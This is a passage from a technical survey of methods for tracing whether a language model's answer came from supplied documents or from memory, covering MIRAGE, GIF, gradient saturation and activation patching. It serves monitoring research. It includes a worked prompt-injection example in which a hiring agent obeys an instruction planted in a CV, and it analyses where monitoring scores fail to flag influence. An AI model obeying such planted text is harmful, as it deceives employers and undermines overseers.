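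The blank baseline is also a problem for ordinary language models, because they never learn a token that means a position holds no information. An embedding of zeros or a padding token is an unfamiliar input to them, and part of the measured change may be a reaction to that. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a diffusion model, whose mask token does have this meaning because the model learns by filling in masked tokens anywhere in a text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds that the output can hardly change along the whole line from baseline to input, even though other changes to the same tokens would alter the answer.

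### MIRAGE: remove the documents, then take gradients

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) adapted a machine translation framework into MIRAGE, a two-step method that uses gradients to generate citations in retrieval-augmented generation. They describe it in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

The removal step runs the model on the finished answer with and without the retrieved documents. At each answer token $y_i$, it compares the two next-token distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart:

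$$m_i = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_i^{\text{with}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{without}}\bigr).$$

Tokens with a score above a threshold count as context-sensitive. For each of these, the gradient step finds the token $y'_i$ that the model would have produced without the documents, after the same preceding words. It then scores every document token $c_j$ by the length of a gradient,

$$a_j = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\bigl(p(y_i) - p(y'_i)\bigr) \bigr\rVert,$$

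and keeps the three highest-scoring tokens or the top 5%. The documents that contain them become the citations.

In the refund case, suppose "37" has a probability of 0.98 with the shop's policy and 0.01 without it. Counting all other tokens as one alternative, the KL divergence is about 4.4. The word "days" follows the number either way, so its score is close to zero. If the model would have produced "30" without the policy, the gradient step identifies the words that raise the probability of "37" relative to "30". In the doubled case, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.98 with the context and 0.95 without it, so its score is only 0.012.

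The removal step has therefore already sorted the answer into tokens that depend on the documents and tokens that don't, before any gradient is computed. This step addresses whether the answer came from a document or from memory, while the gradients only determine which document to cite. Removing all the documents at once also has an advantage over removing them one at a time. If two pages contain the same fact, neither is left to supply it, although the model's memory still can. The model also keeps the answer's earlier words when the documents are removed, so a second "37" later in the same answer would probably score low because the model can copy the first.

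Qi and colleagues set MIRAGE's threshold either from examples that people had annotated or, without annotations, at the average score of the answer's own tokens plus one standard deviation. The second rule flags a token that depended on the documents more than the answer's other tokens did, even if the documents hardly affected any of them. For example, if an answer from memory has four tokens with scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, the last one is flagged.

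Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments on 1,144 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Agreement was 86.7% using the annotated threshold and 83.4% using the relative one. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which checks whether a document implies the answer, reached 84.2% with everything translated into English and 68.0% without translation. MIRAGE, which relies on the answering model's own internals, therefore did about as well as a much larger separate model. But the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it, so a method would lose a point for correctly giving no credit to a travel page that supported the answer but that the model ignored.

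The second test has the same limitation. It used long answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and the entailment model judged the citations. For Zephyr 7B, the citations that the model wrote itself had an F1 score of 30.6, while MIRAGE's had 45.6. For Llama 2 7B, F1 rose only from 26.0 to 27.6, and precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2.

When asked about library alarms, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms. Zephyr and the entailment model both cited a page about using the code to stop a siren after it has gone off, but MIRAGE cited nothing. On another run, Zephyr correctly wrote that the code cancels the alarm, and MIRAGE cited the page. Qi and colleagues present this as a success, and the page doesn't support the first answer. But that doesn't show whether Zephyr misread the page or invented the claim, and nobody could check this independently.

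*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later grouped MIRAGE with corroborative methods, which look for supporting text. That label fits MIRAGE's tests better than its mechanism, which compares what the model does with and without the documents. The paper's own method uses no gradients. It removes one sentence at a time and measures how far the answer's distribution shifts. Its rate of finding the sentence that the test's creators had marked as evidence was about 10.7% higher on average than that of baselines including MIRAGE, and it required less than a quarter of MIRAGE's theoretical computation.

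### Neutaint, or gradients as taint labels

The idea of replacing taint labels with gradients comes from work on ordinary programs. She, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed *Neutaint* because small errors in taint rules add up. For example, after `s := a + b` and `t := s - b`, the rules mark `t` as tainted by `b`, although `t` equals `a`.

Neutaint trains a small neural network to predict, from a program's input bytes, the values that arrive at its sinks, rather than following the program line by line. The training data came from running the program on about 2,000 inputs and recording those values. The gradient of a predicted value with respect to a byte serves as that byte's taint. Many of the sinks are branch conditions, recorded as 1 or 0. The network replaces the jump between 0 and 1 with a smooth slope, so a byte that decides a branch can receive a gradient, which it could not in the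 program itself.

The test used six programs that read files such as PDFs and ZIP archives. What these programs do depends mostly on the headers and other fixed parts of a file, so the file formats showed which bytes should matter. On average, 68% of the bytes Neutaint ranked highest were in those parts. The best rule-based tool, Libdft, averaged 58% on the five programs it could finish and took about 40 times as long. On the sixth, a JPEG library, Neutaint scored only 29%, so a learned imitation of a complicated program can be poor.

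A language model is already a neural network, so its gradients can be computed exactly, without training a second network to imitate it as Neutaint does for programs. But these gradients only describe how the output responds to very small changes around one prompt, and the model may be less smooth there than the networks Neutaint trains.

### Geometric Information Flow

Suman Jana of Columbia University, a co-author of *Neutaint*, later worked with a team to apply the idea to language models. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) defines Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which interprets a gradient score in security terms, as an amount of information, and supports this interpretation with a proof.

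They begin with a span $S$ of the prompt, such as one document or one sentence, and write $x_S$ for its embeddings. They add a random vector $U$ to these embeddings, with an independent Gaussian value of variance $\tau$ in every coordinate, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The model then produces a next-token distribution $\pi(x_S + U)$, from which it draws a token $Y$. The flow from the span is the mutual information between the noise and the token, that is, how much someone who sees $Y$ learns about $U$:

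$$I(U;Y) = \mathbb{E}_U\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(x_S+U)\,\|\,\bar P\bigr),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of the distributions over all the noise. If the noise never affects the next token, the flow is zero. Where noninterference allows no difference at all, GIF compares many runs that differ very slightly and measures how large the difference is.

Nobody can compute $\bar P$ exactly for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate. A small disturbance $u$ moves the model's final hidden vector by about $Ju$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the table of all gradients of that vector with respect to the span's embeddings. The output matrix $W$ converts this into a change $WJu$ in the logits, the scores from which softmax computes the probabilities. How much the probabilities then move depends on the current distribution $p$, through the Fisher matrix $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Putting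 the parts together gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(x_S+u)\,\|\,p\bigr) \approx \tfrac12\, u^\top M u, \qquad M = J^\top W^\top F\, W J.$$

The formula is quadratic because the divergence has its minimum of zero at $u = 0$. Its gradient vanishes there, so the lowest-order information comes from the curvature. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) explains this and uses the same matrix for attribution, without making any security claim.

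Štorek and colleagues next replace the model with a simpler channel that has the same curvature. It multiplies the disturbance by a fixed matrix and adds standard Gaussian noise. Information theory has an exact formula for the mutual information of such a channel, and this becomes the GIF score:

$$\mathrm{GIF}_S(\tau) = \tfrac12 \log\det(I + \tau M) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \log(1 + \tau\lambda_i).$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $M$ measures how visible the span is in the output along one direction of change. With eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 0 and $\tau = 1$, the score is ½(2 + 1 + 0) = 1.5 bits.

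The score bounds the true flow by a short chain of steps. Replacing the unknown average $\bar P$ with the undisturbed distribution $p$ can only increase the average divergence. For small noise, that average is the quadratic formula averaged over $U$, which equals $\frac{\tau}{2}$ times the trace of $M$, the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace term and the log-determinant differ only by something of order $\tau^2$. Hence

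$$I(U;Y) \;\le\; \tfrac12\log\det(I+\tau M) + o(\tau),$$

where $o(\tau)$ stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the noise becomes smaller.

The worked example is a hiring agent instructed to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript, some Python and a bachelor's degree, and also contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant regardless, at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the planted instruction. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow into the recommendation from that instruction, 27 bits from the agent's real instructions and 16 bits from the remaining text.

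The scores are in the right order, which is what an overseer would need to see. The absolute figures are harder to interpret, partly because they depend on the noise level $\tau$. The 82 bits also can't be the information revealed by a single token, since a choice among 150,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. Neutral text scores 16 bits rather than zero, so any alarm needs a threshold.

Calculating all of $M$ would take one backward pass for every coordinate of the hidden vector, or 2,880 passes for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The system therefore estimates only the trace, by sending a few random vectors through the network and back. In a test on 150 output tokens from a small model, a rank-1 sketch, which takes the least computation, ranked the prompt's tokens in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The sizes of the scores were much less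 accurate, with a relative error of 63% at rank 1 and 36% at rank 64.

### What "locally sound" means

Štorek and colleagues wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so there is no reason to doubt the theorem. But it covers less than readers who know taint analysis would expect from the word "sound", because soundness in that field covers any change to the source.

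The theorem concerns tiny disturbances of embeddings. Almost none of the disturbed vectors correspond to words, and replacing "37 days" with "14 days" in the policy is a much larger change. The theorem assumes that the hidden vector responds almost linearly near the recorded prompt, with an error that grows at most with the square of the disturbance. It holds in the limit as $\tau$ goes to zero and does not bound the remainder at the noise level used in practice. It covers one next token at a time.

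The proof also covers only the mathematics. Štorek and colleagues write that a Lean certificate "is not a verification of any deployed model". The proof assumes that the random estimate is accurate, because this has not yet been proved in Lean. Under that assumption, the theorem gives a bound that holds with high probability, again only for vanishing noise.

These limits matter most when a score is close to zero. In another example, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not his street address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, whereas attention in the last layer gives it 9%. This is an improvement over labelling everything, and Štorek and colleagues describe it as an ability to certify zero flow. However, zero flow means only that a small change to the address would not have changed the output, and a different address still might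 have.

### Why the signal vanishes when the model is sure

The Fisher matrix causes a much bigger problem than the small noise does. If a model splits its probability between two tokens, $p$ and $1-p$, the only nonzero eigenvalue of $F$ is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.002 at $p = 0.999$. If $W$ and $J$ stay the same, a span's trace score therefore falls by a factor of 250 only because the model is more confident.

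Xu and colleagues prove the general result, also in Lean. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the logits has the entry $1-p_y$ for the chosen token $y$ and $-p_c$ for every other token $c$. The other probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so the sum of their squares is at most $(1-p_y)^2$, and the whole gradient has a length of at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$. Passing it back to the span's embeddings multiplies it by at most the size of $J_z$, the Jacobian of the logits:

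$$\lVert \nabla \log p_y \rVert \le \sqrt2\,(1-p_y)\,\lVert J_z\rVert.$$

For GIF, the trace of $F$ is $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is at most $2(1-p_{\max})$. The trace of $M$ is therefore at most $2(1-p_{\max})$ times the squared norm of $J_z$. Both signals go to zero as the model becomes certain, unless its logits become more sensitive at the same rate.

A vanishing signal would be harmless if it occurred only when the span made no difference. Xu and colleagues show with two tokens that this isn't so. Let a single number $u$ represent the document. Token $y$ has the logit $\beta u$ and token $c$ has the logit 0, with $\beta = 20$. The recorded document has $u = 1$, so $y$ wins with near certainty. The gradient is

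$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta) \approx 20 \times 2.1\times10^{-9} \approx 4.1\times10^{-8},$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the Fisher score is $8.2\times10^{-7}$. Yet a document with $u = -1$ makes the model answer $c$ with the same certainty. The document decides everything and gets almost no credit. This is line 4 of the toy program again, with a very steep slope in place of the jump.

The same example shows how badly the GIF formula can underestimate the flow when its guarantee is only local. At a noise level of $\tau = 1$, about 16% of the disturbances push $u$ below zero and flip the answer, so the true flow is more than half a bit, but the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ bits. The theorem is still correct, since the formula does bound the flow once the noise is small enough, but an alarm set at any reasonable threshold would not go off.

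Real answers often look like this. If the model copies "37" from the policy with probability 0.999, the policy's score is small, even though the policy supplied the number. If the model answers "Canberra" with the same confidence, the question also scores low, even though the answer depends on it. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model answered from memory or copied the answer with high confidence.

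### How large the effect is in practice

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues sorted calls to four open models by the model's confidence in its output. In the most confident fifth of calls to Qwen3-8B, the tokens it did not output had less than 1% of the probability. Three language models had labelled beforehand which inputs each output visibly used. The table shows the AUROC within the most confident fifth, in per cent.

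| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF, next token | 49.2 | 65.0 | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 62.5 | 75.3 | 69.2 | 66.7 |
| Removing the input | 84.2 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Sightline | 96.0 | 94.0 | 92.7 | 90.9 |

On Qwen3-8B, GIF in its original form did no better than chance, even though removing each input and rerunning the model detected most of the inputs' influence. Xu and colleagues adapted GIF by summing it over the first 32 output tokens, which helps because a longer answer usually contains some uncertain tokens. Their own method, Sightline, relies on attention and so has no factor of $1-p$.

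The weakness also makes GIF's thresholds work poorly for less confident answers. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that GIF would miss 5% of true flows on Qwen3-8B, every miss fell in the most confident fifth of answers, where GIF missed 27.4% of true flows. To catch the other 95%, the threshold had to be so low that GIF also reported 88.9% of the inputs that the output had not used. This is close to the result of the plain taint rule, which takes much less computation.

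These results come from researchers who developed a competing method and wrote their own code for GIF. Their labels also record whether an output reflects an input's content, which differs from the local flow that GIF defines. Neither point is a reason to dismiss the pattern, because the drop occurs where the algebra predicts it, and someone tracing sources wants to know about content rather than infinitesimal noise.

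Štorek and colleagues nevertheless report good results on agent benchmarks, and the way they use the scores probably explains much of the difference. They rank the prompt's tokens for one output token at a time. In the two-token case, the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies every prompt token's score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking, however confident the model is. With a full vocabulary, it cancels only roughly. Xu and colleagues compare scores from different calls on one scale, where the factor doesn't cancel.

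MIRAGE benefits in the same way. Its gradient of $p(y_i) - p(y'_i)$ also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, but MIRAGE uses it only to rank document tokens for an answer token that the removal step has already selected.

An overseer can reasonably use a GIF ranking to choose which passage to read first when an agent has done something odd. The ranking alone can't show whether an answer came from a document or from memory, because memory isn't one of the ranked passages. Deciding that requires the absolute size of the score, which the model's confidence distorts.

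GIF scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter model guided an attack detector nearly as well as scores from the model that had produced the text, which was up to 200 times larger. This is useful when the larger model's internals are inaccessible. But the small model has learned far fewer facts, so the similar performance is further evidence that the scores probably reflect little of what the larger model already knew.

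Using logits instead of probabilities avoids part of the problem. In the two-token example, the gradient of the logit $\beta u$ is 20 regardless of the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues include a score of this kind, called Semantic Scope. Its weakness is that a document may raise all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gap between the two leading logits is a safer target.

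Their Fisher Scope uses the whole distribution. It finds the direction in which changing the final hidden vector most affects the distribution, scales that direction to length 1, and measures how far each prompt token can move the vector along it. The scaling removes the eigenvalue that contains the factor $1-p$. In tests that removed tokens from prompts for word prediction and translation, Fisher Scope and a related score outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

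Dropping the eigenvalue also discards the measure of how much the distribution would move. Neither change helps when the saturation is earlier in the network. When an attention head puts almost all its weight on one position, hardly any gradient reaches the other positions through that head, even if a different document in one of them would have drawn the attention away.

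## Activation patching of copying and recall

Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so they can be close to zero for a document that determines a confident answer. Activation patching instead makes a full-sized change inside the model. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies one internal value, or activation, from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

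In the refund case, the experiment takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the shop's real policy and the experimenter saves its activations. The logit for "37" is 4 higher than the logit for "14".
2. In the corrupted run, the policy gives 14 days and everything else stays the same. The difference is now −2.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. It might be the output of one attention head at the last position. The later layers compute from there, and the difference rises to 2.5.

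The recovered fraction is

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.75.$$

Restoring one head's output recovered three quarters of the difference. Because the question and the model's weights were the same in all three runs, this influence must have come from the policy. A high attention weight would have shown only that the head attended to the policy, not that doing so affected the answer.

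An experimenter can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much the logit difference falls. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads both copy the number, let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when they carry "37" and 0 when they carry "14", and let the logit difference be $6\max(a,b)-2$. Restoring either head in the corrupted run raises the difference from −2 to 4, a recovered fraction of 1. Corrupting either head in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still carries "37". If the difference were $6ab-2$, restoring one head would have no effect, but corrupting one would lower the difference from 4 to −2. Fractions for different heads therefore needn't add up to 1, and a head with no effect in one direction may matter in the other.

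Attention knockout cuts connections between positions instead of replacing values. The experimenter sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before softmax, so that a position gives certain earlier positions a weight of exactly zero and divides its attention among the rest. Cutting the answer position off from the document a few layers at a time shows at what depth information moves from the document to that position. Cutting every later position off from the document in every layer prevents the answer from depending on the document's words at all, because attention is the only route between positions in a standard transformer. But this is noninterference for an altered model, which can answer from memory just as the original can when the document is deleted.

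### Early findings

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the first of these studies, introduced causal tracing to find where models store facts. This kind of patching corrupts the name in a factual prompt with random noise, then restores hidden states one at a time. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used attention knockout to trace how a fact reaches the end of the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) summarise the resulting account in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*: early attention layers gather a name into its last token, feed-forward networks add facts about the entity there, and the last position of the prompt later extracts the requested fact.

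In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that stated a false capital for a country. They identified individual attention heads that favour the prompt's capital and others that favour the memorised one. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) also found attention heads with opposite effects when the prompt and memory disagree. In *From RAGs to Rich Parameters*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing and knockout to retrieval-augmented answers, and concluded that the models relied mainly on the supplied text and very little on memory.

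The most detailed attempt to find separate groups of attention heads for copying and recall suggests that an overseer can't easily tell whether an answer came from context or memory by watching which group is active.

### Two circuits for two kinds of answer

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for two circuits in language models, one for answering from the context and one for answering from memory. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. They took 1,000 factual questions and had a language model write a passage for each. To force answers from the context, they replaced the true answer in the passage with a plausible false one, for example changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to New York. To force answers from memory, they replaced the true answer with a dash, so a model that still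 answered "Seattle" must have supplied it from its weights.

They patched activations from a corrupted run into the clean run to see which components disrupted the original answer. The corrupted run used a passage and a question about something else, such as Big Sur in California. For each component, they copied its corrupted activation at the last position into the clean run and reset all later components to their clean values, to measure only its direct effect on the final logits. The component's score was 1 minus the original answer's probability after patching. They ranked components by this score and added them one by one until the group's combined score passed a threshold.

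About 10 attention heads were enough for a score above 0.95 on answers from the context, while answers from memory required more than 30. Feed-forward networks mattered more for memory in all three models, although in Llama 3 8B the last layer's feed-forward network alone scored 0.9 on answers from the context.

Basu and colleagues describe the overlap between the two circuits as low. The table shows the overlap counted from their lists of heads. Each model has 1,024 heads, and the last column gives the overlap expected between two random lists of the same lengths.

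| Model | Heads for context | Heads for memory | On both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 14 | 30 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 | 83 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Phi-3 | 14 | 55 | 4 | 0.8 |

The overlap is several times larger than expected by chance in every model, and in Llama it includes nearly half of the context heads. An overseer would learn little about an answer's source from activity in one of these shared heads.

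Either list could also include heads that only carry the question's subject to the last position, because the corrupted run changes the question along with the passage. Changing only the passage would have avoided this.

The memory list probably covers only the end of recall. Its four highest-ranked feed-forward networks are between layers 20 and 25 of 32 in all three models. Hochman and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B had usually finished processing the entity's name after about five layers. Patches at the last position measure only direct effects, so they cannot detect work done that early and at another position.

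Basu and colleagues showed that their components can control which source the model uses. On questions the model had answered from memory, they multiplied the largest attention score in the passage by ten throughout three layers of the context circuit, and 92% of the answers then came from the passage. When they switched off the top feed-forward networks in the memory circuit instead, 68% did. Removing the context circuit also reduced accuracy on standard question-answering tests much more than removing random components did. These results are useful for steering a model, but they don't establish that a component's activity on an ordinary prompt identifies the source of the answer.

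### A head that reads the document either way

Basu and colleagues found a few heads in the context circuit that attend almost entirely to the answer's position in the passage. They turned one such head into an attribution method, AttnAttrib. As the model generates each token of its answer, the method records the stretch of the document that this head attends to most. It then ranks the stretches by attention and cites the top ones, which requires no extra runs. On several collections of questions with annotated evidence, AttnAttrib chose the right span more often than gradients, text similarity or asking the model for a citation.

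In a second test, which came closer to measuring causes, Basu and colleagues deleted the cited sentences and measured how much less probable the original answer became. The drop was larger than for the other methods. In one example, the model had said the phrase "Bob's your uncle" arose after Robert Cecil gave his nephew Arthur Balfour a government post. Without the cited sentences, it still named Cecil but wrote only that he had appointed "someone".

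The same head's attention does not show whether an answer came from the document or from memory. When the model answered from memory, the head still attended strongly to the dash that had replaced the answer in the passage. In Llama, one of the two heads shown picking out the answer also ranks fifth on the list of memory heads. AttnAttrib finds where the document has the answer, or should have it, and treats the document as its source. In the doubled case, it would probably cite the travel page whether or not the page affected the answer. Basu and colleagues also added the cited text to the prompt as a hint, which raised accuracy by up to 9%.

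*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) extends the approach to documents with images. To choose its heads, it replaces the evidence with material from another document and measures how much each head's attention there changes. This is a causal test of reading, because it measures the effect on attention and not on the answer. If no passage later scores above the threshold, the method still cites the highest-scoring one, so it cannot report that the answer came from memory.

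### How separate are the routes?

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used relevance propagation instead of patching to search for the two kinds of head. This method starts from the answer's logit and divides the credit for it among the components of each layer in one backward pass. They scored each head by its average credit when the model gave a false answer from an altered document, minus its average credit when the model answered correctly with no document. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads in-context heads and the 100 lowest-scoring heads parametric heads.

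In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the parametric heads did the most damage to answers given without a document. It slightly improved answers from altered documents, as one would expect if memory had been competing with the documents. But removing the in-context heads also made the model noticeably worse at answering without a document. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain that some of these heads process the question, which the model must do whether it answers from a document or from memory. Their term "in-context" therefore covers the question as well as the document, so an active in-context head doesn't imply that the model used a document.

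They also tested the parametric heads with a method close to patching. They took the heads' outputs from a sentence about one person, inserted them while the model processed a question about an unrelated person, and checked whether the answer gave the first person's details. Across the three models, the parametric heads scored 35 to 44 out of 100 on recall, compared with 7 to 13 for random heads. The parametric heads carry facts about people, but often not enough to determine the answer.

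Finally, they trained a simple classifier on heads that copy text to recognise whether the first token of an answer came from the document, and it reached an AUROC of 94% to 98%. In one example, the question is where "llama" originates from, and the classifier attributes "South America" to memory and "Meta" to the document. But all its training documents contradicted the facts, so the score doesn't show how it would classify "Canberra" when a travel page gives the same answer as the model's memory.

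When context and memory don't conflict, the evidence that models use separate routes for them is mixed. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave models a few worked examples before each question. They patched each head's average output from prompts with correct examples into prompts with shuffled ones, and ranked the heads by how much this boosted the right answer. In most of the six small models tested, the top heads for recalling facts such as capitals and currencies overlapped little with those for tasks that require understanding a passage. The passage tasks included judging sentiment and recognising hate speech, so the difference may reflect the kind of task rather than the source of the information.

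*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) finds that a single component can contribute to using both context and memory, which it calls a superposition of the two. This is consistent with Basu's lists, which have some heads in common.

Following entities instead of components could avoid classifying heads. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* models the forward pass as a flow of entities from context and memory. It also points out that an ordinary trained probe cannot adapt to an entity specified later. Patching does not have this limit because the experimenter can choose a new pair of prompts each time.

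### States that carry an answer and states that guide retrieval

Patching an activation can change the answer either because the activation contains the answer or because it directs later layers to retrieve it. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these roles content and routing in *From Parameters to Answers*. They tried to separate the two with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?", where the model has to recall Africa because the prompt doesn't mention it.

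In Qwen-2.5-3B, they compared the hidden vectors at the end of the question for pairs of countries, such as Kenya and China. They fitted a small set of directions that distinguish the continents and treated these as content. They then removed the content from the difference between the two countries' vectors, along with a direction for choosing between records supplied in the prompt. The remainder was their candidate for routing.

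They then edited the vector in layer 32 of 36, using 96 questions about new pairs of countries.

| Edit to the vector | Questions that switched to the other continent |
|---|---|
| Remove the routing direction | 0 of 96 |
| Reverse it | 15 of 96 |
| Replace the whole vector with the other country's | 96 of 96 |

Removing the direction still made the right answer less probable relative to the other continent, and did so more than random edits of the same size. Reversing it also moved the content in the last layer toward the other continent, so the direction can steer what the model retrieves. The effect of removal on later content was too uncertain to confirm, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needs this direction to recall the fact.

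Content resembles the toy program's explicit flow, in which line 2 passes a value from `d` to `a`. Routing resembles the implicit flow through the test on line 4. It is even more like the table lookup that Schwartz and colleagues discuss, because it selects a result without becoming part of it. The page about Australia's Parliament House could influence the answer "Canberra" in this way, by affecting which content the model retrieves from its weights.

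An ordinary patch can't separate content from routing. It copies the whole vector and so moves both together, which is presumably why it switched all 96 answers. The comparison with programs is also limited, because a programmer can point to the line that contains the `if`, whereas Wei and colleagues had to fit their directions to a few examples, and the results depend on how they did it. In three models, removing a routing direction shared by all countries had less effect in later layers, while removing content still mattered there. But in Qwen, edits using routing directions fitted separately to each pair of countries still had an effect in later layers. Those edits were also about five times as large, so we can't tell from this experiment whether direction or size made the difference.

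Content directions fitted to answers such as "Africa" also shifted answers such as "African" in all three models. But when the prompt defined an arbitrary code for each continent, the directions worked for only one of the 11 codes that the models could use reliably.

### One alternative at a time

A patch compares only two of the values a source could have, so finding no effect doesn't establish noninterference, which covers all of them. Suppose a customer asks whether she has more than 30 days to return the lamp. Replacing the policy's 37 days with 45 leaves the answer at "yes", and every patch between those two runs will show no effect on it. That experiment alone would suggest that the policy played no part, but replacing 37 with 14 changes the answer to "no".

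Testing only some of the possible documents weakens only negative results. One pair of documents that gives different answers is enough to disprove noninterference, the claim that the document doesn't affect the answer, and the patch then shows a route by which the difference reached the answer. An experimenter can try more alternatives, and studies usually average over hundreds of prompts, but an average doesn't bound the risk of missing an effect on the particular answer an overseer has to judge.

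The doubled case causes a further problem because its clean and corrupted runs are so alike. If the logit difference in favour of "Canberra" is 4 with the travel page and 3.8 without it, a patched value of 3.9 gives a recovered fraction of 0.5. The two runs differ by only 0.2, so a little noise could change that fraction to 0 or 1.

The choice of corrupted value can also change the paths that patching finds through the model. Hochman and colleagues tested recall with a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue and took the corrupted values from a prompt about Bill Gates. When they instead reused the model's own earlier values, the main path through the layers hardly changed, but alternative paths in Llama ended around layer 18 on average rather than layer 14.

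### Backup components

Those alternative paths are a more serious obstacle. Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that has to process an entity's name for the model to give the right answer. These sets, the main paths, averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers. In just over 80% of 2,000 prompts per model, they also found a different set of layers, longer and deeper, that produced the same fact.

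Such backups can hide the effect of a broken component, as in the example with $\max(a,b)$. Related work calls this the hydra effect, in which other components take over when an experimenter disables one. Backups might also partly explain why the places where patching locates a fact are often not the best places to edit it. Hochman and colleagues discuss this older puzzle, but their own explanation is that the model has to transform the entity's representation several times before the fact is available.

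Restoring a backup component can reveal an effect that breaking it alone would hide, and an experimenter can also break several components together. Neither method makes a negative result conclusive, because the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. Hochman and colleagues used a step-by-step search and regard their count of alternative paths as a lower bound. They also can't tell whether the model uses those paths in an ordinary run or only when an experimenter blocks the main one. The doubled case leaves the same uncertainty about whether the model ordinarily uses memory.

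### What conflict experiments leave out

Most of these studies made the document contradict memory, because the answer shows which source the model followed only when the two disagree. The model may still be using the other source too. Wei and colleagues showed this for two remembered facts, using a prompt that named two countries and asked a base version of Qwen for one capital. In more than half of the test questions, they could get either capital from the same edited internal state, depending on a small further edit, so the capital that the model would not have given was still available inside it. Versions trained to follow instructions did not pass this test, so the result may not be general.

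Supplied context and internal memory may not compete when they agree. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay Between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, classify the relation between the two sources as supportive, complementary, conflicting or irrelevant. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, object that earlier work modeled a binary choice along a single direction, which cannot represent two sources that reinforce each other. They use two directions, so that both contributions can be high at once. Augenstein also reports that conflicts are rare in text that real searches retrieve and that synthetic datasets exaggerate their effect.

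Findings from conflict experiments may also apply when there is no conflict. Kahardipraja and colleagues chose their heads using altered documents, and removing the in-context heads also reduced accuracy when the documents were correct, including on a second collection of questions. This is some evidence that the same heads work in both situations, but these heads also help process the question, so removing them could reduce accuracy whichever source the model uses. AttriWiki instead avoids conflicts from the start, using a probe that predicts the source from hidden states.

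Patching can test the doubled case, where the page and the model's memory could each supply the answer, in a way that deleting parts of the context, as ContextCite does, cannot. Hochman and colleagues' method can freeze an entity's representation at its embedding, before the layers have added any facts to it. With the travel page in the prompt, an experimenter could freeze "Australia" wherever it occurs and see whether the model still answers "Canberra", then unfreeze it and cut off attention to the page. If the model answered "Canberra" both times, that would suggest that either source was enough without the other. A different answer in the first run would be harder to interpret, because the model may need to process "Australia" to find the right sentence on the page. An unchanged answer in that run wouldn't be conclusive either, since the model might recall the fact at a later position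 that the experimenter hadn't frozen.

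## ContextCite, which removes parts of the context

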